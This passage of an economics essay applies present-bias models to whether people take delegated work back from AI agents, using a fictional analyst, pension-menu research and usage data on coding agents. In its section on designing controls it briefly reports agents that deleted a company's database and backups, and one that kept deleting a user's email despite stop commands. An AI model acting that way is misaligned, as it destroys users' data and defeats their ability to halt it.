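| She has to decide today | She acts if any option is worthwhile | She may still decline | She may still decline | She takes a simple option |
| She plans to act soon | Yes, and she is wrong | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | She acts now |
| She fully understands her own present bias | She acts, perhaps after a short delay | No change | No change | No change |

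Overload and procrastination differ most clearly in how the number of options affects people. If a plan with five funds added one that was better but needed a lot of paperwork, the menu model predicts that participation could fall, while overload predicts almost no change. If the plan instead added twenty funds that were obviously worse than the existing ones, a naive procrastinator would ignore them, but someone overwhelmed by the length of the list might give up.

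People's intentions also help distinguish choice overload from the menu model, but only if researchers follow people over time. An employee who finds the menu overwhelming may also say that she will join next month, perhaps just to end the conversation. The menu model makes the stronger prediction that she sincerely expects to join, has a particular choice in mind, and is repeatedly wrong about when she will make it. She should also be relatively untroubled, because she thinks the matter is nearly settled. Chernev and colleagues found four measures of overload equally sensitive, including regret, dissatisfaction and putting off the choice, but the menu model predicts only that people will put off the choice.

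Choice overload and procrastination can overlap as explanations. Comparing funds is unpleasant and its reward is delayed, so a naive person may put it off, and a longer menu gives her more to put off. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving employees a clear recommendation but still requiring them to complete laborious forms to follow it. Overload should then largely disappear, while procrastination could continue.

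The Vanguard records can't distinguish between these explanations. They show whether an employee contributed in 2001, but not whether she meant to, which funds she had considered or how well she understood her own habits. Iyengar acknowledges that non-participants may be "simply waiting to decide". In a footnote, Iyengar and Kamenica say that the number of funds affects participation only by changing how quickly people join. If so, employees with long menus would be delaying rather than refusing, which would fit procrastination. But the participation study they cite for this covers a single year and doesn't report how quickly anyone joined.

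Even knowing when people joined wouldn't be enough to identify procrastination without some record of what they had planned. An employee who has spent three years intending to compare the funds next weekend appears in Vanguard's records as a non-participant, and so does one who decided in her first week to pay off her mortgage instead.

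## Telling procrastination from reasonable waiting

An analyst who leaves her report with an AI agent for a year can look like she is procrastinating even when she has good reasons, just as some employees have good reasons for staying out of a pension plan. She might be waiting to learn whether taking it back is worth the effort, or she might like the agent's work.

### When it pays to wait

Suppose the full return takes 10 units of effort, and the charity will announce next month whether it is replacing its donations database. If it keeps the database, relearning it is worth 22 to the analyst in total. If it replaces the database, her new knowledge will soon be useless, and the return is worth 2. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and she has no present bias.

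If she acts now, she gets 12 on average for 10 units of effort, a gain of 2. If she waits, she can do the return only if the charity keeps the database. That gives her an even chance of gaining 12, or 6 on average, minus whatever she loses from the month's delay. So she should wait if she would lose less than 4 from the delay.

That difference of 4 is the *option value*, which is what a person gains by waiting when she will learn something that could change her decision. Lecture slides by Zhao list four conditions for it: the payoff is uncertain, she can learn more by delaying, she is able to delay, and the decision is hard to reverse. Some common excuses for waiting don't meet these conditions. If the analyst wonders whether she would still enjoy writing the report, she won't find out by going another month without writing it. She also has little reason to wait before pausing the agent for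 a week, because she can easily undo that.

Option value can justify delaying an investment that looks clearly profitable. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 after costs, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because it would lose more in sales by waiting than it would gain from learning the price. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

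Having more ways to take work back can make waiting more valuable, even for someone with no present bias. Suppose the analyst can also do a limited return, which takes 2 units of effort and is worth 6 whatever happens to the database. If this were the only return available, she would do it today and gain 4. If she can do either return but not both, she can wait for the announcement and then choose the full return (a gain of 12) or the limited one (a gain of 4). Waiting now gains her 8 on average, so she waits if the month's delay reduces her gain by less than 4.

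A manager would see the analyst drop the limited return as soon as the full one became available, as a naive procrastinator does in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. Unlike that procrastinator, this analyst will do one or the other next month. She would have less reason to wait if she could do the limited return now and the full one later. If the full return still takes 10 units, that plan is worth 7 on average, so she would wait only if waiting the month lost her less than 1.

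Research on investment has found similar effects. Bobtcheff and Villeneuve (2007), in *To Invest or Not To Invest*, studied a choice between two mutually exclusive projects when input and output prices are both uncertain. They proved that it is never best to invest when the two projects would pay the same. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2006), in *Irreversible investment in alternative projects*, found that a firm choosing between a small and a large project may do best to build the small one at moderate prices and the large one at high prices, but wait at prices in between. So a rise in the stakes can stop even an unbiased person from acting, as it did the procrastinator in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example.

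The simplest explanation for the analyst's inaction is that she is content to leave the report with the AI. If every way of taking it back requires more effort than it is worth to her, she has nothing to put off. She may still tell colleagues that she means to take it back, because that sounds conscientious. It might help to ask whether she would take it back if today were her last chance. A procrastinator would say yes, unlike someone who is content.

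Some people would rather never do a task than do it now, yet they keep planning to do it, like Crawford's would-be exerciser, who always intends to start tomorrow. By O'Donoghue and Rabin's definition they aren't procrastinating, because a procrastinator would rather do the task now than never.

### What completion dates can't show

An observer who knows exactly when people finish a task may still be unable to tell whether they are present-biased. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who has to do a task by a deadline. The effort it would take varies randomly from day to day, and only she can see it. Even without present bias, she may delay because the task might be easier tomorrow.

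In one of their examples, two people have ten days to pay a parking fine or lose a further $5 each. One has no present bias, while the other has a β of 0.7 and knows it. The effort of paying follows a different distribution for each person. On half of all days, it is below about $2.70 for the unbiased person and below $1 for the biased one. Their chances of paying on any given day never differ by more than about one percentage point.

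The biased person is fussier about which day she picks, but she has more easy days to pick from. In the example, the unbiased person acts on the first day only if the effort is below about $1, with about a 15% chance of a day that easy. The biased person acts only if it is below about 20 cents, with about a 14% chance.

If the effort a task takes is drawn afresh each day from the same distribution, anyone who fits the β–δ formula becomes more likely, or at least no less likely, to act as the deadline approaches. A last-minute rush therefore isn't proof of present bias. Heidhues and Strack also proved the converse for people who are fully sophisticated or fully naive. For any pattern of completion dates with this property, and almost any β and δ, some distribution of effort would produce exactly that pattern.

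Researchers can estimate β by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of payoffs, but the assumption then determines the estimate. In a 2021 version of the paper, Heidhues and Strack imagine an observer studying a person with no present bias (β = 1). The observer knows the true average and spread of her payoffs but assumes the wrong shape. The resulting estimate of β ranges from about 0.56 to 0.82 across four standard shapes.

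Having several deadlines doesn't make procrastination much easier to tell from reasonable waiting either. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023, *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*) simulated a task with penalties after 20, 40 and 60 days. Once they adjusted the distribution of effort, simulated people with present bias (β = 0.8) behaved almost exactly like those without it. The researchers also note that people may delay because they forget, and suggest testing this with reminders, which should affect only those who have forgotten.

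The theorem doesn't strictly cover the analyst, because she has no deadline and her benefits begin only when she finishes. Heidhues and Strack treat this case separately, and in it an observer could in theory learn something about how biased people think they are. But it is still hard to tell procrastination from reasonable waiting. Suppose the full return brings her 2 units of benefit a week and takes 10 units of effort in a quiet week but 40 in a busy one, and one week in ten is quiet. If she waits for a quiet week, she loses about 20 in benefits and saves 30 in effort, so she is right to wait, even though about one time in eight she will still be waiting after twenty weeks.

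### Four signs and their weaknesses

The analyst may be procrastinating as in the menu model, waiting for news about the full return, or content with the agent. To tell which, an observer needs to know what she planned, what she learned and how she responds to a change in her options. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| | Procrastinating | Waiting for news | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
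| The dates she sets | Pass repeatedly, though she has learned nothing new | Move if the news is late | She sets none, or doesn't mean them |
| Someone removes the full return | She does the limited return | She does the limited return | She does nothing |
| Her predictions of when she will act | Too early, again and again | Right on average | Right |
| Whether she should have acted at the start, given what she knew then | Yes | No | No |

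**Missed dates.** An observer can rarely be sure that the analyst learned nothing new, since she may have had a headache or an urgent email on Monday morning. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) shows that, in a choice between two options, such private information can reconcile a person's changes of mind with consistent preferences unless she reverses her ranking every time.

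Strack and Taubinsky illustrate this with a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did so on the day. Present bias could explain this, but people without it could make the same choices. Strack and Taubinsky suppose that people slightly prefer the unhealthy snack on 80% of days (by 1 unit) and strongly prefer the healthy one on the rest (by 5 units). Someone who doesn't know what kind of day it will be should choose the healthy snack in advance, and will usually want to switch on the day. If 38% of people don't know in advance and the others do, the numbers match the experiment.

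The naive analyst in the menu model reverses her ranking every time, since she always wants to start next Monday and never does. But an observer sees only a limited number of Mondays and can't rule out that she was waiting for a quiet one, which might have come next.

**Removing an option.** If the analyst does the limited return once the full one is gone, she wasn't content with the agent's work. But she may still have been waiting sensibly for news about the full return, and removing it removed her reason to wait. The test can therefore distinguish procrastination from reasonable waiting only if she wasn't expecting news. Freeman's test, which checks whether adding a date makes someone finish later, has a similar weakness because it assumes that she knows in advance how much effort the task will take on each date. Removing an option can also do harm if she was about to use it.

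Asking the analyst how likely she is to start by a given date is better than asking whether she intends to. If she is waiting for a quiet week, she should say 10%. If she says 90% for each of three Mondays in a row and misses them all, her estimates are probably too high, because three accurate, independent predictions of 90% would all fail only once in a thousand times.

Some researchers measure how wrongly people predict their own behavior by offering them contracts that pay according to what they later do, but the payment itself can get people to act. A wrong prediction also isn't enough to tell why the person was wrong. Breig and colleagues found that students missed their plans partly because they were too optimistic about how much free time they would have.

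Regret is an unreliable sign of procrastination. A naive procrastinator would reject her whole course of delay at any time, including the first Monday, if she could see it. But nobody can show it to her then, and she expects to act within a week, so she may feel no regret for months. Asking her later brings in hindsight. Someone who waited sensibly for news about the database will also wish she had started earlier if the news is good. A better test is what she should have done given what she knew at the time, though people may not remember that accurately.

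Economists also look for people who pay to limit their own later choices, but this test would miss the analyst if she is fully naive. It could also miss her if her weeks vary a lot, because she would have a good reason to stay flexible. Heidhues and Strack show that when the effort a task takes is drawn at random each day, even a present-biased person who is fully aware of her bias never wants an earlier deadline.

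### Two users of the same agent

Suppose Ruth and Daniel work at different charities and use the same agent to write a weekly donations report. In April, both say they want to relearn the database and take the report back. By the end of July, the agent has written seventeen reports for each of them, and nothing in its records distinguishes the two cases.

Ruth's charity is due to decide in July whether to keep its database. Taking the report back from the agent would require 10 units of effort and be worth 22 or 2, as in the earlier example, and she loses 1 for each month she waits. In April, waiting three months is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to her and acting immediately is worth 2, so she waits. She writes down that she will start in the week after the decision if the charity keeps the database, and will otherwise leave the report with the agent. In July the board postpones its decision to August,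 so she moves her date by a month. She is still right to wait, but she wouldn't be if she expected the decision to take more than another four months.

Daniel's charity isn't planning any changes. Every Friday he says he is 90% sure that he will start on Monday, and every Monday he says the same about the following week. When a colleague asks what he expects to find out in the meantime, he has no answer.

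Ruth missed one date because the board was late, while Daniel missed seventeen for no reason he can name. His predictions are the strongest evidence that he was procrastinating. In August, the only person who could train him on the database left, and he took back the commentary the next Monday. This shows that he wasn't content with the agent's work, but Ruth would have done the same if she had lost the full return in May.

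In the same month, Ruth's board decides to keep the database. She says she wishes she had started in April, which would have given her four more months of benefit, but she would still advise someone in her position to wait for the decision. Daniel would advise someone in his position to start at once. He is very probably procrastinating in the loose sense of delaying in a way he never planned and wouldn't endorse. It is harder to tell whether he delays because of present bias or because he believes next week will be quieter.

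Ruth had a good reason to wait until August, but she could also be present-biased. Suppose she is naive and her β is 0.7. She would have behaved the same way until the board's decision. After it, doing the return immediately is worth 0.7 × 22 − 10 = 5.4 to her, while doing it a month later is worth 0.7 × (22 − 10 − 1) = 7.7. So she would put it off until September, and then until October, even though she had nothing left to find out.

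## Whether the argument holds for AI

Ruth and Daniel are fictional, and nobody knows how many real AI users resemble Daniel. For extra ways of taking work back to leave a real person doing nothing, five things have to be true:

1. Taking the work back requires effort now and brings its benefits later.
2. She wants the work back, in the sense that she would rather do it now than never.
3. She overestimates how soon she will act.
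4. One of her ways back is ambitious. It comes first in her plans, but takes a lot of effort for what it brings each week.
5. Nothing makes her act by a particular date.

Recent studies support some of these premises for some people, but they contain almost nothing about ambitious ways to take work back from AI. Unless one of the options is ambitious, an extra option can't cause this kind of harm.

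### Interrupting an agent

The best data on how people regain control from AI are about momentary takeovers, which the argument doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

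Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they weren't just slowly giving up control. They stopped it in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

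Few of these interruptions were attempts to take over the work. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step themselves, but both groups took over only the current task.

Present bias gives people little reason to put off an interruption when the effort and the benefit are both immediate, and the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

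Present bias matters more if a mistake won't need repairing until next month. Suppose stopping the agent takes 1 unit of effort. To a user with a β of 0.7, avoiding 3 units of later repairs feels like avoiding 2.1, so she still interrupts. Avoiding 1.2 units feels like avoiding 0.84, so she lets the mistake go. That may be a bad choice, but she isn't procrastinating, because she can't plan to interrupt this turn next Monday. The menu model applies only to tasks that she can put off and still expect to do.

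The same goes for permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, and its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, but people also miss the harmful ones. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

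These testers probably clicked "approve" out of habit, not because they planned to read the prompts more carefully later. Users do push back when they have something more substantial to judge, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which became the default on several of its subscription plans on 14 August 2026. The approval and interruption rates from February predate this change.

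Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks on websites with an agent. They measured how often users returned control to the agent after stepping in, and called this the "handback" rate.

They sorted the users into four groups. Some rarely stepped in, some stepped in often, some made brief corrections and then let the agent continue, and some stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. The last group came closest to taking work back, but the tasks took less than two minutes on average, and these users still did their next task with the agent.

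### Effort now and benefits later

The evidence mostly supports the premise that the effort comes first when people take work back from AI for good. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested people without AI after some of them had worked with an AI assistant. Of those who had an assistant, 61% used it mainly to get answers, and they later did worse and gave up on more of the tasks than everyone else. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been the least motivated. But they also did worse than they had beforehand, which a lasting difference in motivation wouldn't explain.

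Working without AI can also feel harder than it is. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 said they felt dependent on chatbots. One knew they could learn without a chatbot, but found it "much more intimidating" to tackle a new problem that way. Others said their skills had faded, which would make it harder to go back to working without AI the longer they waited.

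However, some of the extra effort of working without AI would recur every day. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, asked 119 software professionals what would happen if they lost their AI tools for a day. Forty-five said that their work would be slower or take more effort.

This difference matters in the menu model because the analyst's benefit from the full return, 2 units a week, already subtracts the effort of writing the report. If writing it without the agent took 2 more units of effort a week than she had assumed, the benefit would be zero. She would then have no reason to take the report back, and leaving it with the agent wouldn't be procrastination.

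Cutting back on a chatbot fits the model less well than taking a scheduled job back from an agent. In the model, a person has to make an effort only once, but someone who wants to rely less on a chatbot has to resist it repeatedly. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026) concluded in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* that students who set limits on their AI use needed self-control across hundreds of decisions, while using AI freely required none.

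Teenagers who want to leave Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, have a similar problem. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), many described quitting and then coming back days or weeks later. One had deleted the app "countless times". Present bias may well explain why they returned, since the comfort was immediate, but they had already quit, often promptly, rather than putting off a task while they planned a better one.

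### Whether people want the work back

The evidence on this premise is mixed. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who ask chatbots to settle personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. Fifty-two people donated their chat histories, about 140,000 prompts, and then saw an analysis of how often they did this. They had underestimated it, and afterward often said they meant to do it less.

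So some of them wanted to take back part of their own judgement. But they said so just after seeing a report that had surprised many of them, and their intention may not last. They also hadn't been putting anything off before they saw it, because they hadn't realised how much they relied on AI.

People who do realise it may not mind. In Milton and colleagues' study, dependent participants found chatbots more exciting than the others did and were keener to use them in their jobs. Many valued the time they saved. One programmer felt pressure to work faster and saw little benefit in spending hours on a problem unaided. The questionnaire had no question about whether participants planned to cut back.

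In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might lead people to believe false things or act against their own values, for example by sending an intimate message that the AI had written. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the worrying ones got more approval than average.

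Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may show either a weakness of short-term approval or a robust human desire to defer. They found some support for the first explanation, because some users regretted messages they had sent and felt the words weren't their own. But someone who regrets one message may still want AI to write some of the others.

Most of the software professionals said they often planned to use AI more in their work, yet many also said they often planned to rely on it less and failed. Those in mid-career reported planning to increase their use most often and having the most difficulty reducing it. These answers are hard to reconcile, but perhaps the professionals wanted AI for some tasks and not for others, which the questions didn't distinguish.

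Some users seem to want work or judgement back, while others seem content. None of these studies tested whether users would take it back if today were their last chance.

### Whether people act later than they expect

De Souza Santos and colleagues asked the most relevant question, which was how often people had planned to rely less on AI at work but been unable to follow through. "Often" and "very often" were common answers. This fits the premise, but the respondents answered most of the questions about addiction similarly, including whether they became irritable when AI was unavailable. When they described a day without AI in their own words, few mentioned any emotional reaction, and 35 of the 119 said it would make little or no difference. Some may have tended to agree with whatever they were asked.

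Even if the answers are accurate, they don't show that people were overconfident. Someone who planned to rely less on AI and failed may have expected to fail. Researchers would have to record predictions like Daniel's to show naivety.

In the study of students' limits, Padiyath and colleagues asked 217 students in a programming course to write their own rules for using AI, such as trying for half an hour before asking it for help. Nobody enforced the rules. The students wrote them in week 2 and reviewed them in weeks 5 and 11, for a small amount of course credit.

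Of the 185 students who completed the last review, 58% said the exercise had changed how they thought about using AI. But 13% said they forgot about their rules between reviews, and 11% said they dropped them under pressure. Some students may be in both groups. The figures count only what students chose to mention, so more may have broken their rules.

A student who forgets her rules needs a reminder and may not have been overconfident. Students who gave in under pressure fit the premise more closely. Procrastination led one of them to use AI, after starting assignments "way too last minute", but that student had put off the homework, not the decision to rely less on AI.

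Some people foresee the temptation. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), a study of AI in education, one participant with constant access to AI said, "if I want to learn I have to force myself to not use it". This participant sounds more like O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated person than their naive one.

There is little direct evidence on whether people misjudge when they will take work back from AI. The best reason to expect that they do is that people in the effort experiments outside AI foresaw only part of their own present bias.

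### Whether an ambitious return displaces a modest one

No published study appears to have varied the number of ways people can take work back from AI and then measured whether they took it back. Huq and colleagues gave all participants the same agent. Padiyath and colleagues let students write as many rules as they liked, but didn't compare students who considered many with those who considered few. The central claim about added options is therefore untested for AI, as it is in other settings.

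A rough calculation suggests that the premise could easily hold. Suppose the analyst is fully naive, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, and needs 16 hours to relearn the database and 3 hours to take back just the commentary. Benefits can be measured in hours too, by how much tedious work she would do to get them. If taking back the commentary has a benefit of 1.5 hours a week, she does it at once when it is her only option.

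If she can also choose the full return, she does neither whenever the full return is worth between about 1.6 and 7.1 hours a week. Few people would value having a weekly report back at more than seven hours of work a week, so having that option probably harms her. With a β of 0.88, which is nearer the average in Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis, the range shrinks to between about 1.6 and 2.4 hours, so the option of an ambitious return would do harm in only a few cases.

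The students' rules are some evidence against the premise. Any student could have chosen the ambitious option of giving up AI for the whole course, yet many settled for modest rules, such as trying for five minutes first. However, they had to write something in week 2 to get the credit, so they couldn't hold out for a better plan later. The model would also predict modest choices under that deadline.

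### Whether anything forces a date

Individuals usually have no deadline for taking work back from an agent. An agent with a weekly task continues until somebody stops it. The analyst has a report due every Monday, but she meets that deadline by leaving the work with the agent.

Deadlines for the work can even make people less likely to take it back from AI. Several students in Padiyath and colleagues' study abandoned their rules for using AI because an assignment was due. But the students also took two supervised exams without AI, which gave them fixed dates by which they needed to be able to program on their own, and the analyst has no such dates.

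Other people set some of the dates for deciding, but those dates may favour delegation. When Anthropic made the automatic check the default in Claude Code, people on the affected plans who had never chosen a setting moved to it without doing anything. Some of those who had chosen another setting got one prompt asking if they wanted to switch. A person who kept putting off supervising her agent more closely would have ended up supervising it less.

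### Managers, budgets and visible failures

The argument fails where somebody sets and enforces a date, and much of the work that people hand to AI belongs to organisations, which have managers and deadlines that individuals lack. Daniel's manager could end his delay by telling him to relearn the database by the end of May. The manager might also judge Daniel's chances better than he does, and wouldn't have to endure the relearning.

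But the manager first has to notice that someone should take the work back, and an agent that delivers an adequate report every Monday gives no cause for concern. The manager can also put off arranging the training, because it disrupts this month's work and its benefits come later, perhaps to a successor.

An organisation can easily restore some kinds of control. Anthropic mentions a customer, Garner Health, that switched all 550 of its employees to the automatic check through its central settings. An administrator can turn the check off in the same way. But if the employees have forgotten how to do the work, changing a setting won't restore their skills.

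Two well-known reversals from 2025 suggest that firms act when something visibly goes wrong. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again while keeping the assistant.

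Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff's union said calls were increasing and challenged the cuts. In August the bank reversed them and admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed.

Both firms took work back in response to poor service or a public dispute, not on a schedule set in advance. Two cases can't show how common this is, especially since a firm that keeps meaning to take work back but never does is unlikely to announce it. The cases also don't show procrastination, because both firms seem to have changed their minds about the AI rather than put off a plan.

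They do fit one of the menu model's predictions, that a conspicuous failure can end procrastination by making each week of delay more harmful. A less visible loss, such as no longer being able to answer questions about the figures, may never do enough harm in any single week to end the procrastination.

### When the best way back keeps changing

AI is also improving quickly, so the best way to take work back this year may be a poor one next year. On this view, someone who delays is like Ruth, because she might get a better tool for relearning the database or find that the agent has become so reliable that she no longer wants the report.

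That is sometimes right, but only when waiting saves more than it loses. Suppose the analyst has no present bias and knows that a new tool will cut the effort of the full return from 10 units to 4. Waiting for it would save her 6 units of effort but lose her about 2 units of benefit a week, so she should wait only if the tool will arrive within about three weeks. If she has no idea when it will arrive, "AI is changing fast" is a weak reason to leave things as they are.

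The tool could rescue the naive analyst, just as a colleague's notes on the database would. But the procrastination starts again if the tool also makes a more ambitious task possible. Suppose she could now spend 10 units to take back the report and check the underlying records, for a benefit of 2.5 a week. She would plan to do both, and would leave undone even the easier task of taking back the report alone. If better options keep appearing, each one can displace the last before she gets round to it.

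Better AI might also make it harder for people to keep their skills while they wait. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and fades when AI does the work. She delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her. Depending on where she starts, she ends up either highly skilled and doing everything herself, or unskilled and delegating everything.

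With their standard settings, a person who is as skilled as the AI loses her skill in the long run if she starts by delegating more than a certain share of her tasks. That limit is a third if both score 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their formula gives a ninth if both score 0.8. They also prove that for a person of any given skill, a better AI never raises the limit.

These are properties of a mathematical model, not measurements of people. They also suggest another reason work might stay with AI. People in Huang and Vishnoi's model respond to the AI's work looking better than theirs. Nobody makes a plan and fails to keep it, and the same thing would happen even if people had no present bias.

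### The people who care most

If the menu model applies to AI, the people who most want to regain control may plan the most and do the least. This is an inference from O'Donoghue and Rabin's result about higher stakes. No study appears to have compared how much AI users care about regaining control with how much they regain.

The table shows three versions of the fully naive analyst. All have the same present bias (β = 0.7) and the same two options, but they differ in how much they care about the work.

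| | Benefit of the limited return (effort 2) | Benefit of the full return (effort 10) | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the commentary | 1 a week | 1.05 a week | Limited return, at once |
| Wants to understand the whole report again | 1 a week | 2 a week | Nothing |
| Badly needs to understand all of it | 3 a week | 6 a week | Full return, at once |

The first analyst sees little point in relearning the database, so she takes back only the commentary. The second has a better reason to act but takes back less work. The third cares so much that she won't delay even a week. The inference therefore fails for people who care as much as she does, and for people who fully understand their own present bias.

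Someone who worries about the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might well resemble the second analyst. She would want to understand her work thoroughly again, and taking back a few paragraphs of commentary would seem too small a step. Telling people that staying in control of their work is important could also turn the first analyst into the second, who leaves the whole report to the agent, unless it made the matter urgent enough to turn her into the third.

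## Designing ways to take work back

An analyst who takes back none of her report because she wants to understand all of it again would do better with fewer options for taking work back. But many people who study AI agents want users to have more controls. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, concludes that users need controls between full delegation and doing all the work by hand. The two recommendations mostly concern different kinds of control, so they conflict less than they seem to.

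### Many controls, few lasting returns

Users need ways to limit what an agent may do, to stop it, and to undo what it has done, and no single control does all three. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, so a stop button would have come too late. Another agent kept deleting a user's email after she sent stop commands from her phone, and she lost more than 200 messages before she could reach her computer.

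Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, also asks for many kinds of intervention. While a car is parking itself, the driver might stop it to let children walk past, steer it briefly, or tell it to keep further from a tree this time. These interventions are temporary by definition, and the AI takes over again afterwards. Herrmann adds that if users had to intervene routinely, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the AI.

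The menu result doesn't apply to controls like these, or to interrupting an agent, because people can't put off using them. An agent could therefore offer a dozen controls for use during a task, and a separate page that lists only one or two ways to take the job back for good.

The separation isn't perfect. It makes sense for a parking car to resume by itself, but if an agent resumes a weekly report after every pause, each pause is only a temporary fix. The agent's software could count these interventions and, if the analyst had rewritten the commentary four weeks in a row, ask whether she wanted to take it back permanently.

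The table shows how several remedies would affect the fully naive analyst, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 as before. Her limited return takes 2 units of effort and yields 1 a week, and her full return takes 10 and yields 2.

| Remedy | What it changes in the model | What she does | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the full return | She has no ambitious option to plan on | Limited return, at once | Anyone who would have done the full return |
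| Make the full return easier | The ambitious option takes less effort | Full return, if it takes no more than about 4.5 units | Whoever pays for the help |
| Offer the full return only after the limited one | She can't skip the small step | Limited return, at once, and then she probably stops | People who are ready for the full return |
| End the agent's job on a set date | Doing nothing no longer leaves the work with the agent | Renews the agent, if that is easy | People who aren't ready to do the work |
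| Require a choice or set a deadline | She can't wait another week | Full return, if her next chance is at least three weeks away | People with a good reason to wait |

The evidence for these remedies comes from pension plans, experiments with students and mathematical models. None of these studies tests the remedies with AI, so applying the evidence there is an extrapolation.

### Removing the ambitious option

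In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) studied how removing options can help people with present bias. They represent a project as a network in which each point is a stage of progress and each link between points is a piece of work. At every point, a naive person picks the route that seems to take the least effort, counting the next link in full and discounting the rest. Removing an option means deleting a point or a link.

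In one of their examples, a student has to finish two projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no projects, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Completing the course is worth 16 to her, and her β is ½.

She does no project in the first week. In the second week, doing one project now and one later feels like 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 units of effort, while leaving both for the last week feels like 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the last week she faces 9 units of effort for a reward that feels like 8, so she drops out.

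The instructor can prevent this by requiring one project by the end of the second week, which deletes a single point from the network. The student then does one project in each of the last two weeks and gets a reward of 16 for 9 units of effort. Kleinberg and Oren note that removing options can never help someone without present bias.

Removing an option sometimes backfires, because a person may need it to get started even if she never uses it. Kleinberg and Oren imagine somebody who takes up the violin because she wrongly believes she will work hard enough to play in concerts. She ends up playing for pleasure and is glad she learned, but she wouldn't have started if playing for pleasure had been the only prospect. Similarly, an analyst might take back the commentary only because she thinks she will go on to take back the whole report. Kleinberg and Oren acknowledge that keeping the more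 ambitious option for this purpose can amount to deceiving the person.

Working out which options to remove from a large project is also hard. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) cites an earlier proof by the same authors that, for a project with n points, even finding a removal within a factor of √n/3 of the best is NP-hard. For 900 points that factor is 10, so no fast method can guarantee a result within ten times the best, unless P = NP. This hardly matters for the analyst, since a designer could check every possible menu of four options by hand.

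A more practical difficulty is that a designer doesn't know her β. Albers and Kraft describe two runners, Alice and Bob, training for a race. Alice's β is just below ½ and Bob's is just above it. Alice picks the easier training routine and finishes the race. Bob is slightly less biased, so he starts the harder routine, switches halfway and gives up before the race.

A fee of half a unit for switching would keep Bob on the harder routine, so he would finish too, and neither runner would ever pay the fee. Albers and Kraft show that fees like this are at least as powerful as removing options, and that a computer can quickly find a set of fees within a factor of two of the best. In the menu model, a charge of about 2.4 units for every week the agent kept the report would get the naive analyst to do the full return, but few users would welcome such a charge.

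Removing the full return also hurts people who would have done it. It raises the naive analyst's long-run utility from 0 to 97 but lowers that of an analyst with no present bias from 188 to 97. If everyone gets the same menu and is one of these two types, removal helps on average only if more than about 48% are naive. Fully sophisticated analysts would lose nearly as much as those with no present bias, since at worst they would otherwise do the full return two weeks late.

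The best evidence on the effects of shortening a real menu of options comes from a large American nonprofit employer. *Simplifying Choices in Defined Contribution Retirement Plan Design* (Keim and Mitchell, 2016) examines the employer's removal of 39 of the almost 90 funds in its retirement plan. Employees had from July to October 2012 to move their money out of these funds. If they did nothing, the plan moved it to a fund suited to their age.

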